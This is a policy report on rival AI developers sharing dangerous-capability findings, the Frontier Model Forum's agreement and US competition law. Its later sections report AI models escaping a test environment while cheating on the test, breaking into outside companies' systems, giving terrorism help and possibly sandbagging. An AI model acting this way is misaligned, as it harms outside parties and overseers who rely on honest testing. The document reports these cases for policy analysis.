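# Sharing dangerous-capability findings between rival AI developers, and the limits set by competition law

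## The finding, the rivals and the law in outline

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test those models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence, from such a test or from an incident, that a model has one of these abilities. A developer with such a finding can add safeguards, delay the release or stop training the model. It can also tell its competitors, who are probably building similar models and may soon face the same problem.

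Telling rivals about a finding raises two questions. The first is whether it leads them to test their own models, protect them better or even pause too. The second is what one competitor may tell another, given that competition law (antitrust law in American usage) exists to stop competitors from agreeing on how much they will produce and when they will sell it.

### What a finding consists of

A rival can learn very little from a bare score. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what a developer should report about a chemical or biological test so that outsiders can judge it. Their standard covers public reports, mainly on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method), but a competitor would need much the same information to act on a finding.

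The report starts with a threat model, which sets out who might misuse the AI model, by what route, and which of its abilities would make the difference. In the example that McCaslin and colleagues give, a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree tries to synthesise one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. Their main obstacle is specialised laboratory technique, so the worrying ability is the ability to give accessible, PhD-level advice on it. The report then describes the test, including the number and format of its questions and how the testers graded the answers, and identifies the exact version of the model. It should also list the safeguards that were active during the test, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can score low even if it has the knowledge, and a user may later extract that knowledge by getting round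 the refusals. Elicitation, meaning the prompts and other techniques with which testers try to draw out a model's best performance, matters for a similar reason, because weak elicitation produces a falsely reassuring score.

The result needs a margin of uncertainty and a baseline, usually the score of human novices or experts on the same questions. It also needs an interpretation, preferably one the testers fix before they run the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, since the questions are easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so the model needs more testing.

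Stronger evidence comes from an uplift study, which compares people who have access to the model with people who do not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that developers' safety policies largely require that the users in such a study be non-experts, that the model's help enable them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and that the improvement be statistically significant and large enough to matter. Few studies come close to meeting these requirements. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that most have asked participants to write hypothetical attack plans or laboratory protocols. Describing a dangerous procedure is much easier than carrying it out, especially for a beginner. The 2025 study put people with no laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory, but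 it was only a small pilot.

The two sorts of evidence can also conflict. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score about 52% on a virology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, against about 22% for human experts. Yet it describes the help that models give across the whole practical chain of steps as low and uncertain, and newer models do not always give more. Some of that unevenness may be an artefact, because a model may underperform on a test it recognises. Developers cannot simply wait for better data, because large studies with human participants take months while models change from week to week, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes.

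A finding is therefore a judgement on mixed evidence, which each company makes against its own threshold. A rival could accept every number in it and still see no reason to stop. To run the test on its own model, the rival would need the questions and the elicitation method, which may contain hazardous biological detail or trade secrets. For public reports, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out hazardous detail and show it instead to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which can then vouch for it.

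### Why a developer that pauses watches its rivals

A pause keeps one developer's model from would-be attackers. If a competitor releases a model with the same ability a few weeks later, attackers can use that one instead. The developer that paused has then lost ground in the market, and the public has gained only a short delay. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists among the questions facing the industry whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow good practice rather than cut corners. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the same difficulty as a collective action problem: developers would all be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting.

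Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy in response to this problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company will no longer pause if it believes that it does not lead its competitors. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

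Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from 8 July 2026, contains the fuller argument. Anthropic argues there that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It has also adopted commitments that depend on competitors. It aims to stay in line with its stricter, industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A company with such a policy needs to know something about its rivals' conduct to decide its own.

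The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and developers do sometimes pause alone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay, and that smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed that day to their own voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules. So a developer can evidently stop some of its work for some weeks whatever its rivals do. This is weaker evidence about a pause of many months, and Amodei argued that only a law would make everyone comply.

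### Developer A and its four messages

In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C sell access to competing general-purpose models in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. A tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives a novice usable help with a pathogen protocol, the step-by-step laboratory procedure for working with a dangerous microbe. A stops training the model.

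This is a more drastic response than Anthropic's policy prescribes for a similar ability. Where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and deploy such weapons, Anthropic plans on filters against dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions from them, and security for the model itself. A has decided that in its case these are not enough. It now considers four messages to B and C:

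1. The finding, and how to test for it.
2. The fact that A has paused, and the date on which it expects to resume.
3. A question: will B and C pause as well?
4. A proposal that all three undertake to pause until their models meet a stated safety threshold.

A could send only the first message, which concerns a hazard and leaves B and C free to respond as they choose. Some developers already share information of this kind under a voluntary agreement of March 2025 within the Frontier Model Forum, their joint non-profit body for safety and security. By giving the resumption date in the second message, A would also disclose part of its commercial timetable, and Felstead lists projected release dates among the facts that can weaken competition between rivals. In the third message, A would invite B and C to disclose their plans in return. The undertaking in the fourth would bind all three companies.

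Lawyers draw the line in roughly the same place. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats from coordinating the pace of development, output or release dates. Since 2014 the American agencies have offered some comfort about sharing threat information in cybersecurity, but that precedent does not necessarily cover such coordination. This is awkward for A, because the messages that would most reassure it about its rivals also carry the most legal risk.

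### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, is the provision that matters most for A. It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade among the American states or with foreign countries, and it makes taking part in one a felony. The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would cover a great deal of ordinary business. Two people who form a partnership, for example, restrain trade between themselves in some sense, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. A Section 1 case therefore requires an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade.

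The agreement requirement protects much of what A might do. Felstead considers a violation unlikely if A stops training for its own reasons, with no express or implied understanding with anyone, even though A's output falls. Courts have also refused to find an agreement where the few firms in a market merely watch and adapt to one another. But an agreement does not have to be signed. The Justice Department's manual for criminal cases, which Felstead quotes, refers to an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors. The agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone carried it out. If B and C accepted A's proposal of a joint pause, the agreement would exist before either had paused any training.

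Courts usually judge whether a restraint is unreasonable by one of two standards. Under the per se rule, they presume that certain agreements between competitors are harmful and condemn them without proof of actual effect. Price fixing, market division and bid rigging are the standard examples, and Felstead adds agreements to restrict output. Defendants may not offer a justification, so a court that applied this rule to a joint pause would not weigh A's evidence about pathogens. Under the rule of reason, which governs most American antitrust cases, the court examines the agreement's purpose and effects and asks whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. An intermediate standard, the "quick look", applies to arrangements whose harm to customers would be plain to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics.

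The choice of standard could determine whether A's proposal is lawful. Felstead sees a considerable risk that courts would apply the per se rule to a pausing agreement, because the companies would be agreeing to curtail the research, development and supply of models. He also notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with. A joint pause over a dangerous capability might well be such an arrangement.

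Several parties can bring a case, so satisfying only one of them does not protect a developer. The table follows the FTC's guides.

| Who can act | On what basis | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sherman Act | Civil court orders; alone among the four, criminal penalties |
| Federal Trade Commission | The FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, which every Sherman Act violation also breaches | Orders to stop the conduct |
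| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law, for residents or for the state as a purchaser; the state's own antitrust law | Civil remedies |
| Private businesses and individuals | Clayton Act of 1914; state antitrust laws | Triple damages; court orders |

The criminal penalties for a company include a fine of up to $100 million. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the conspirators' gain or their victims' loss exceeds $100 million, the maximum fine can rise to twice the gain or loss. According to the FTC, prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing. An executive who proposed a pause out of fear of a pathogen would seem an unusual defendant, but Section 1 contains no exception for good motives.

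Private plaintiffs are more likely to sue than the government, since they bring most American antitrust suits. If five million subscribers showed that an unlawful joint pause had cost them $10 each, their loss would be $50 million, which the court would triple to an award of $150 million. They could sue even if the Justice Department sympathized with the developers.

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and asked to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that such a slowdown makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs accept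 that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and object only to what they describe as an agreement to do so together. When Huamani wrote on 19 September, the allegations were untested and the companies had not yet commented.

Courts and authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom use different terms but ask similar questions about whether competitors coordinated and whether their coordination restricted competition. They also look for a "concerted practice", in which firms do not reach an agreement but replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

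## What rival developers share now

The largest American developers share safety information with one another despite these legal limits. They do so mainly through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025. All of the forum's members signed it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

The Forum has had a mandate to create such a channel since its launch in July 2023, so the agreement took 20 months to arrive. For about a year of that time the Forum worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The agreement covers three categories of information:

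- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be, how they operate and what technical traces they leave.
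- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could do harm on a large scale. The Forum mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

A's pathogen finding belongs under capabilities of concern. Competitors have less reason to be open about capabilities than about attackers. Attackers are a common enemy, and security teams in many industries share information about them. Disclosing a capability of concern, however, may show rivals how far a company's own product has advanced.

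A's other three messages seem to fall outside the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting...* (12 May 2026) says that anything members share has to fit one of the three categories. Neither a date for resuming training nor a proposal to pause fits any of them.

### What the members have shared

Nearly all the public evidence about these exchanges comes from the Forum, which depends on industry funding. Its most specific examples date from before the agreement, when lawyers were still working on it and the Forum was trying out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Outsiders have only the Forum's account as evidence that these briefings took place. Neither example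 concerns a dangerous capability in an unreleased model.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members "have successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which is a capability finding. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. This result is more tangible, although the Forum said in February that it would share more about it later in the year.

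The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* repeats the three categories but includes no example of an exchange. It gives much more detail about the Forum's research fund, including the number of grants, the sums and some of the projects. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Forum calls the first year encouraging and says the exchanges have made members' models safer, but it does not identify any improvement or the company that made it.

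*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 4 June, added little. Meserole confirmed that all six members were party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". He described a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and attackers, and referred to the February update for details. He also asked, more than a year after the members signed, for clear guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law.

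The agreement's existence, signatories and scope are well documented. The Forum says that members have used it and that this made their models safer, but these claims rest on the Forum's word. They are plausible, and the Forum has a good reason to withhold details, because a published collection of jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. That reason hardly applies to publishing the number of exchanges in each category.

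The text of the agreement is not public either. The Frontier Model Forum's standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications: the announcement, the progress update and the issue brief. None of them sets out an event that would trigger sharing. There may be no such event, since the issue brief treats sharing as an ongoing activity, unlike the incident reports that companies must send to an authority after something has gone wrong. The publications also do not disclose how much the members share or, more importantly, whether any member has ever passed on test results for an unreleased model. The Forum's statements would be true whether members exchanged such results every month or had never done so.

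### How much detail A could give

In the same month as the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which advises on how widely to circulate the details of a biological test. The advice reflects early thinking among the members and is not binding. A detailed report may give a would-be attacker useful knowledge, and even a vague one may draw attention to a method of attack that few people had considered. To address both dangers, the Forum sorts the contents of a report into three tiers.

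| Tier | Who receives it | What it usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, the field of biology, an outline of the method, the participants' background, the models tested, the main results and the study's limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important vendors and intermediaries | The full threat model, the detailed method, a detailed analysis of the results, and the techniques used to improve the model's performance |
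| 3. Private | Those responsible for protecting the model: its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

Most of A's first message belongs in Tier 2, which the Forum expressly says includes other developers. A could explain to B and C how a novice might misuse the model, how A ran the test and drew out the model's best performance, and why A considers the result alarming. A would probably tell the public much less. The Forum accepts that once a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

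Some of the most useful details could still be too sensitive to share. For a threat of very high magnitude, the Forum recommends keeping the full threat model mostly private, even within trusted networks. If A's pathogen could start an epidemic, B and C might receive only an outline. The test questions are a private dataset and so belong in Tier 3, but the Forum makes an exception for developers that want to help others assess their models. They may consider sharing their own test sets through a trusted network such as the Forum, which would let B and C repeat A's test.

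The exact prompts that produced the protocol are harder to share because they reveal a specific vulnerability. The Forum would keep them in Tier 3 until the developer has fixed the vulnerability or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. In the meantime, A could tell its rivals that such a weakness exists, as long as it did not identify the model or the method. But B may need the prompts most, because they might work on its model too. The Forum allows private disclosure to parties whose decisions depend on the information. Its examples are the model's developer, the companies that deploy it, its evaluators and national security bodies, so A would have to argue that a competitor with a similar model also qualifies.

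The tiers sort information by its value to an attacker, so they do not help with A's other messages. For example, knowing when A will resume training is of no use to a terrorist.

### The cross-tests of 2025

The best-documented exchange between rivals took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, through the interface that ordinary software developers use. Each also relaxed some of its own external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the work, which took place in June and early July. To reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings, the companies exchanged their results before publishing both reports on 27 August.

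Anthropic mostly studied how the models tend to behave under pressure. It used a version of its own model, Claude, to stage thousands of long simulated conversations, then examined them using automated scores, automated summaries and staff review. It tested four OpenAI models, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's models. They were more worried about the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These models gave detailed help with improvised bombs and with planning terrorist attacks when the instructions for a simulated deployment encouraged it, usually after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

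OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than o3. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. In tests for invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates in tests for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal.

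Both companies warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models better and had more access to them, and Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Still, the exercise avoided one difficulty with passing on a finding, since a company that runs its own test on a rival's model does not have to hand over the questions or explain how to draw out the model's best performance. A could try its pathogen test on the models that B and C already sell, although it would need their help to switch off the filters.

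It could not test their unreleased models in this way, which are the ones a pause in training would affect. The 2025 exercise is also weak evidence that a rival's finding changes what a company does. OpenAI said Anthropic's results on misuse broadly matched its own existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released before the reports came out.

### Sharing against Chinese copying

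A member has confirmed to the press only one use of the Forum's channel, and it had a commercial purpose as well as a safety one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is usually far cheaper than starting from scratch. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. The American developers object when competitors, especially in China, distill the American companies' models in breach of the terms of service.

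The companies hope that sharing information will help them detect the practice more easily, identify those responsible and block them. OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The other details come from unnamed sources.

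The companies argue that copied models are dangerous because they often lack the safeguards of the originals. Copies also sell for less, and one of the unnamed sources said US officials estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Each participant therefore has a financial reason to contribute. B and C would gain no comparable reward from A's finding, and acting on it might mean giving up a product launch. Even with money at stake, the exchange of information about copying remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, Hindustan Times reports.

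### The talks of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later discussed safety more broadly. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* adds that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver, a point on which the companies differ. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says the talks were about cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development.

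A standards body appears to be the main project. OpenAI confirmed on the same day that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the discussions had begun before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

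By late September the planned body had been named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The founders hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, people familiar with the plan told The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

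According to a Chinese account of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the proposed body would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors and write rules on how developers report safety incidents. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.

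Incident-reporting rules might eventually give A a standard way to describe its finding. As of September, however, the three companies had not published a joint text on the scope of their talks or announced whether they would exchange safety test results, according to Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The talks show that the three companies can meet repeatedly about safety, but it is unknown whether they told each other anything about their unreleased models.

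### Who is missing, and what members need not do

Several important developers do not belong to the Forum, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If B were a member and C were not, A could use the agreement to brief B but not C. According to the annual report, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record on safety, and a clear intention to contribute in order to join. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as future work and did not name any company that had agreed to take part.

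On 29 September 2026, SpaceXAI, under its former name xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Nvidia and four of the Forum's members: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. A company could keep that promise without disclosing any findings about its own model.

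DeepSeek is much further from any such arrangement, since it is one of the companies whose alleged copying the American developers are trying to stop. Its absence is particularly serious because most Chinese developers let users download their models and run them on their own computers. If DeepSeek released a model with the ability that A had found, it could not recall the copies that users had downloaded.

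Members can keep a finding to themselves, and outsiders would probably never learn of it. The Forum argues for leaving the choice to them. It warns in the issue brief that companies become less candid when disclosure might bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage, so a duty to share could produce guarded and useless reports. But a voluntary system does not remove those fears. A developer has more to lose from disclosing an alarming result than from disclosing a minor jailbreak, and its rivals most need to hear about the alarming result.

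If A does share its finding, the agreement limits what B and C may do with it. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include testing models, strengthening safeguards, training a model to correct a known safety gap, and revising internal safety policies. Pausing is not on the list, but B could still use A's information to test its own model and then stop training based on its own result. The Forum has published no rule requiring B to run the test, tell A what it found or reconsider its release.

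## Whether a briefing can turn one pause into several

Since nothing obliges B and C to act on A's finding, A has to hope that the finding will persuade them by itself. That hope depends on five premises:

1. B and C do not already know of the danger.
2. They believe A's evidence.
3. The evidence applies to their own models.
4. Believing it makes a pause the better choice for them.
5. Each expects the others to pause as well.

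### What B and C would have to believe

B and C may have found the danger already. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A's warning could therefore reach a company that had seen the same result in its own model weeks earlier and decided to carry on. But developers can miss what their own models have done. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, in one case as early as April. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*, reports that the company had not noticed until it reviewed its records.

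Even if B knows of the danger, it may not know that A is worried too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

B also has reason to distrust a warning from a competitor that would profit if B slowed down. Commentators voiced this suspicion when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would help established companies at the expense of newcomers.

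Both are opinion pieces about a call for slower development and regulation, whereas a laboratory result is easier for B to check than a rival's motives. A can give B as much of the test as is safe to share and let B run it. A can also pause first. A would lose money and market position by pausing but nothing by issuing a warning, so a developer that was bluffing would be less willing to pause. The pause is only convincing if B can see it and has no other explanation for it, such as a shortage of chips.

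A finding about one model may not hold for another. The break-ins of 2026 seemed similar but happened in different ways. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that those models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from their test environment while trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic's models did not need to escape, because a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's Claude models also behaved differently from one another. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that some stopped after recognising that they had gone beyond the test, while older ones carried on.

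A's finding is therefore mainly a reason for B to test its own model. A finding about a pathogen protocol may be reason enough to test, since developers probably train their models on much of the same published science. Companies can also share a weakness through a supplier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that one outside testing firm, the Israeli startup Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

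B could accept all of A's evidence and still continue, because much of the harm from an attack would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm of this kind. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is more optimistic. He argues that users will avoid AI agents that do not follow their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). The argument about users applies better to unreliable products than to dangerous ones, since a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet loses nothing if the same model can also help a terrorist. Liability and the prospect of harsh regulation after an attack give B stronger reasons to care.

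Recruitment may add some pressure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some recruits name a practice only to fit in with their new employer.

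B could also add filters and limit the model to approved users instead of pausing its training. The public might be just as safe, but A would still be the only one to have paused.

B may be willing to pause only if C does too, and B cannot easily check whether C has. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* observes that a data centre training a new model looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and had a credible way to show it. A pause in releases is easier to monitor than a pause in training, because B can see whether C has released a model.

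### An invented game

A small game shows how B's choice to pause depends on both its belief in the danger and its expectations about its rivals. Two developers each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

- If both pause, each gets 0.
- If one continues alone, it gains 10 and the one that paused loses 9.
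- If both continue, each gains 2.
- The danger is real with probability *p*. If it is, each developer that continues has a 0.3 chance of causing an accident, independently of the other. An accident costs both developers 100, and a second one adds nothing to the loss.

When only one developer continues, the expected loss to each developer from an accident is 0.3 × 100 × *p*, or 30*p*. When both continue, the chance that neither causes an accident is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one accident is 0.51 and the expected loss to each is 51*p*. Subtracting these losses gives the full table.

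| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −9 − 30*p*; B: 10 − 30*p* |
| **A continues** | A: 10 − 30*p*; B: −9 − 30*p* | A: 2 − 51*p*; B: 2 − 51*p* |

If A expects B to pause, continuing brings A 10 − 30*p*, which is less than 0 when *p* is above 1/3. If A expects B to continue, pausing brings −9 − 30*p* and continuing brings 2 − 51*p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above 11/21, or about 0.52. The same holds for B.

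Whatever the other does, each developer does better by continuing if the value is below 1/3 and by pausing if it is above 11/21. Between the two, each should pause only if it expects the other to pause.

At *p* = 0.4, for example, both developers get 0 if both pause. If one pauses and the other continues, the one that continues gets −2, so neither has a reason to continue if it expects the other to pause. But the one that pauses gets −21, which is worse than the −18.4 that each gets if both continue. Pausing therefore makes sense for A only if it is at least 57% sure that B will pause too. The required confidence falls quickly as the evidence gets stronger, from 88% at *p* = 0.35 to 31% at 0.45 and 9% at 0.5.

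Strong evidence can therefore lead B to pause without any agreement. If A's briefing raises B's estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6, B will pause without asking what A intends to do. If the briefing raises it only to 0.4, B also needs some assurance about A. That would have to come from A's other three messages, the ones that draw scrutiny under competition law. Most findings rest on mixed evidence, so A should expect that a briefing alone will often not be enough.

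When the evidence is weak, assurance that the other developer will pause is not enough to make a developer pause too. At *p* = 0.2, each developer gets −8.2 if both continue and 0 if both pause, so they would be better off pausing together. But a developer that was certain the other would pause would gain 4 by continuing. The developers would therefore need a commitment with a penalty for breaking it.

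The game also gives B a reason to be careful with A's warnings. A gets more if B pauses, whatever A itself does, so A has an interest in making B overestimate *p*, especially if A is secretly still training.

The result depends on who bears the harm. Suppose the public bore half of it, so that each developer lost 50 instead of 100 in an accident. A developer that expected its rival to continue would then continue too, even if it was certain that the danger was real. It would join a rival's pause only if *p* was above two thirds.

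A briefing can also increase the gain B expects from continuing. B may have doubted that anyone could soon build a model with such skill in biology, which would be valuable to drug companies as well as useful to terrorists. A's finding shows that the capability is within reach. Suppose this raises the gain from continuing alone from 10 to 16. At *p* = 0.4, a developer whose rival pauses now gets 16 − 12 = 4 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If the rival continues, continuing is still better, at −18.4 against −21. So each developer continues whatever the other does, and both end up with −18.4. With the larger gain, assurance would not solve the problem at any value of *p*. A briefing that raised *p* to 0.6 would still persuade B to pause, but one that raised it to 0.4 would not, even if B trusted A completely.

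### Research on races and cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, analyse the general form of this game. They identify five conditions that make a developer more likely to cooperate:

- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- It expects a large benefit if everyone does.
- It loses little if it cooperates alone.
- It gains little by exploiting the cooperation of others.
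- It expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

A's finding mainly affects the last of these, because it makes the result of carrying on look worse. It does not reduce the loss of 9 that a developer suffers by pausing alone, and it may increase the temptation to exploit a rival's pause. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, as Amodei describes the American companies.

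Other parts of their analysis are more encouraging for A. They consider a game played only once too pessimistic a model, because real developers deal with each other repeatedly and can build trust or retaliate. They also acknowledge that being first may be worth less in AI than they assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader. By cooperation they mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which leaves companies free to compete on everything else. A could ask its rivals for this without asking them to pause.

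*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another's capabilities. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, each with a level of capability and a chosen level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also mind losing to each other. At the highest level of this "enmity", a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

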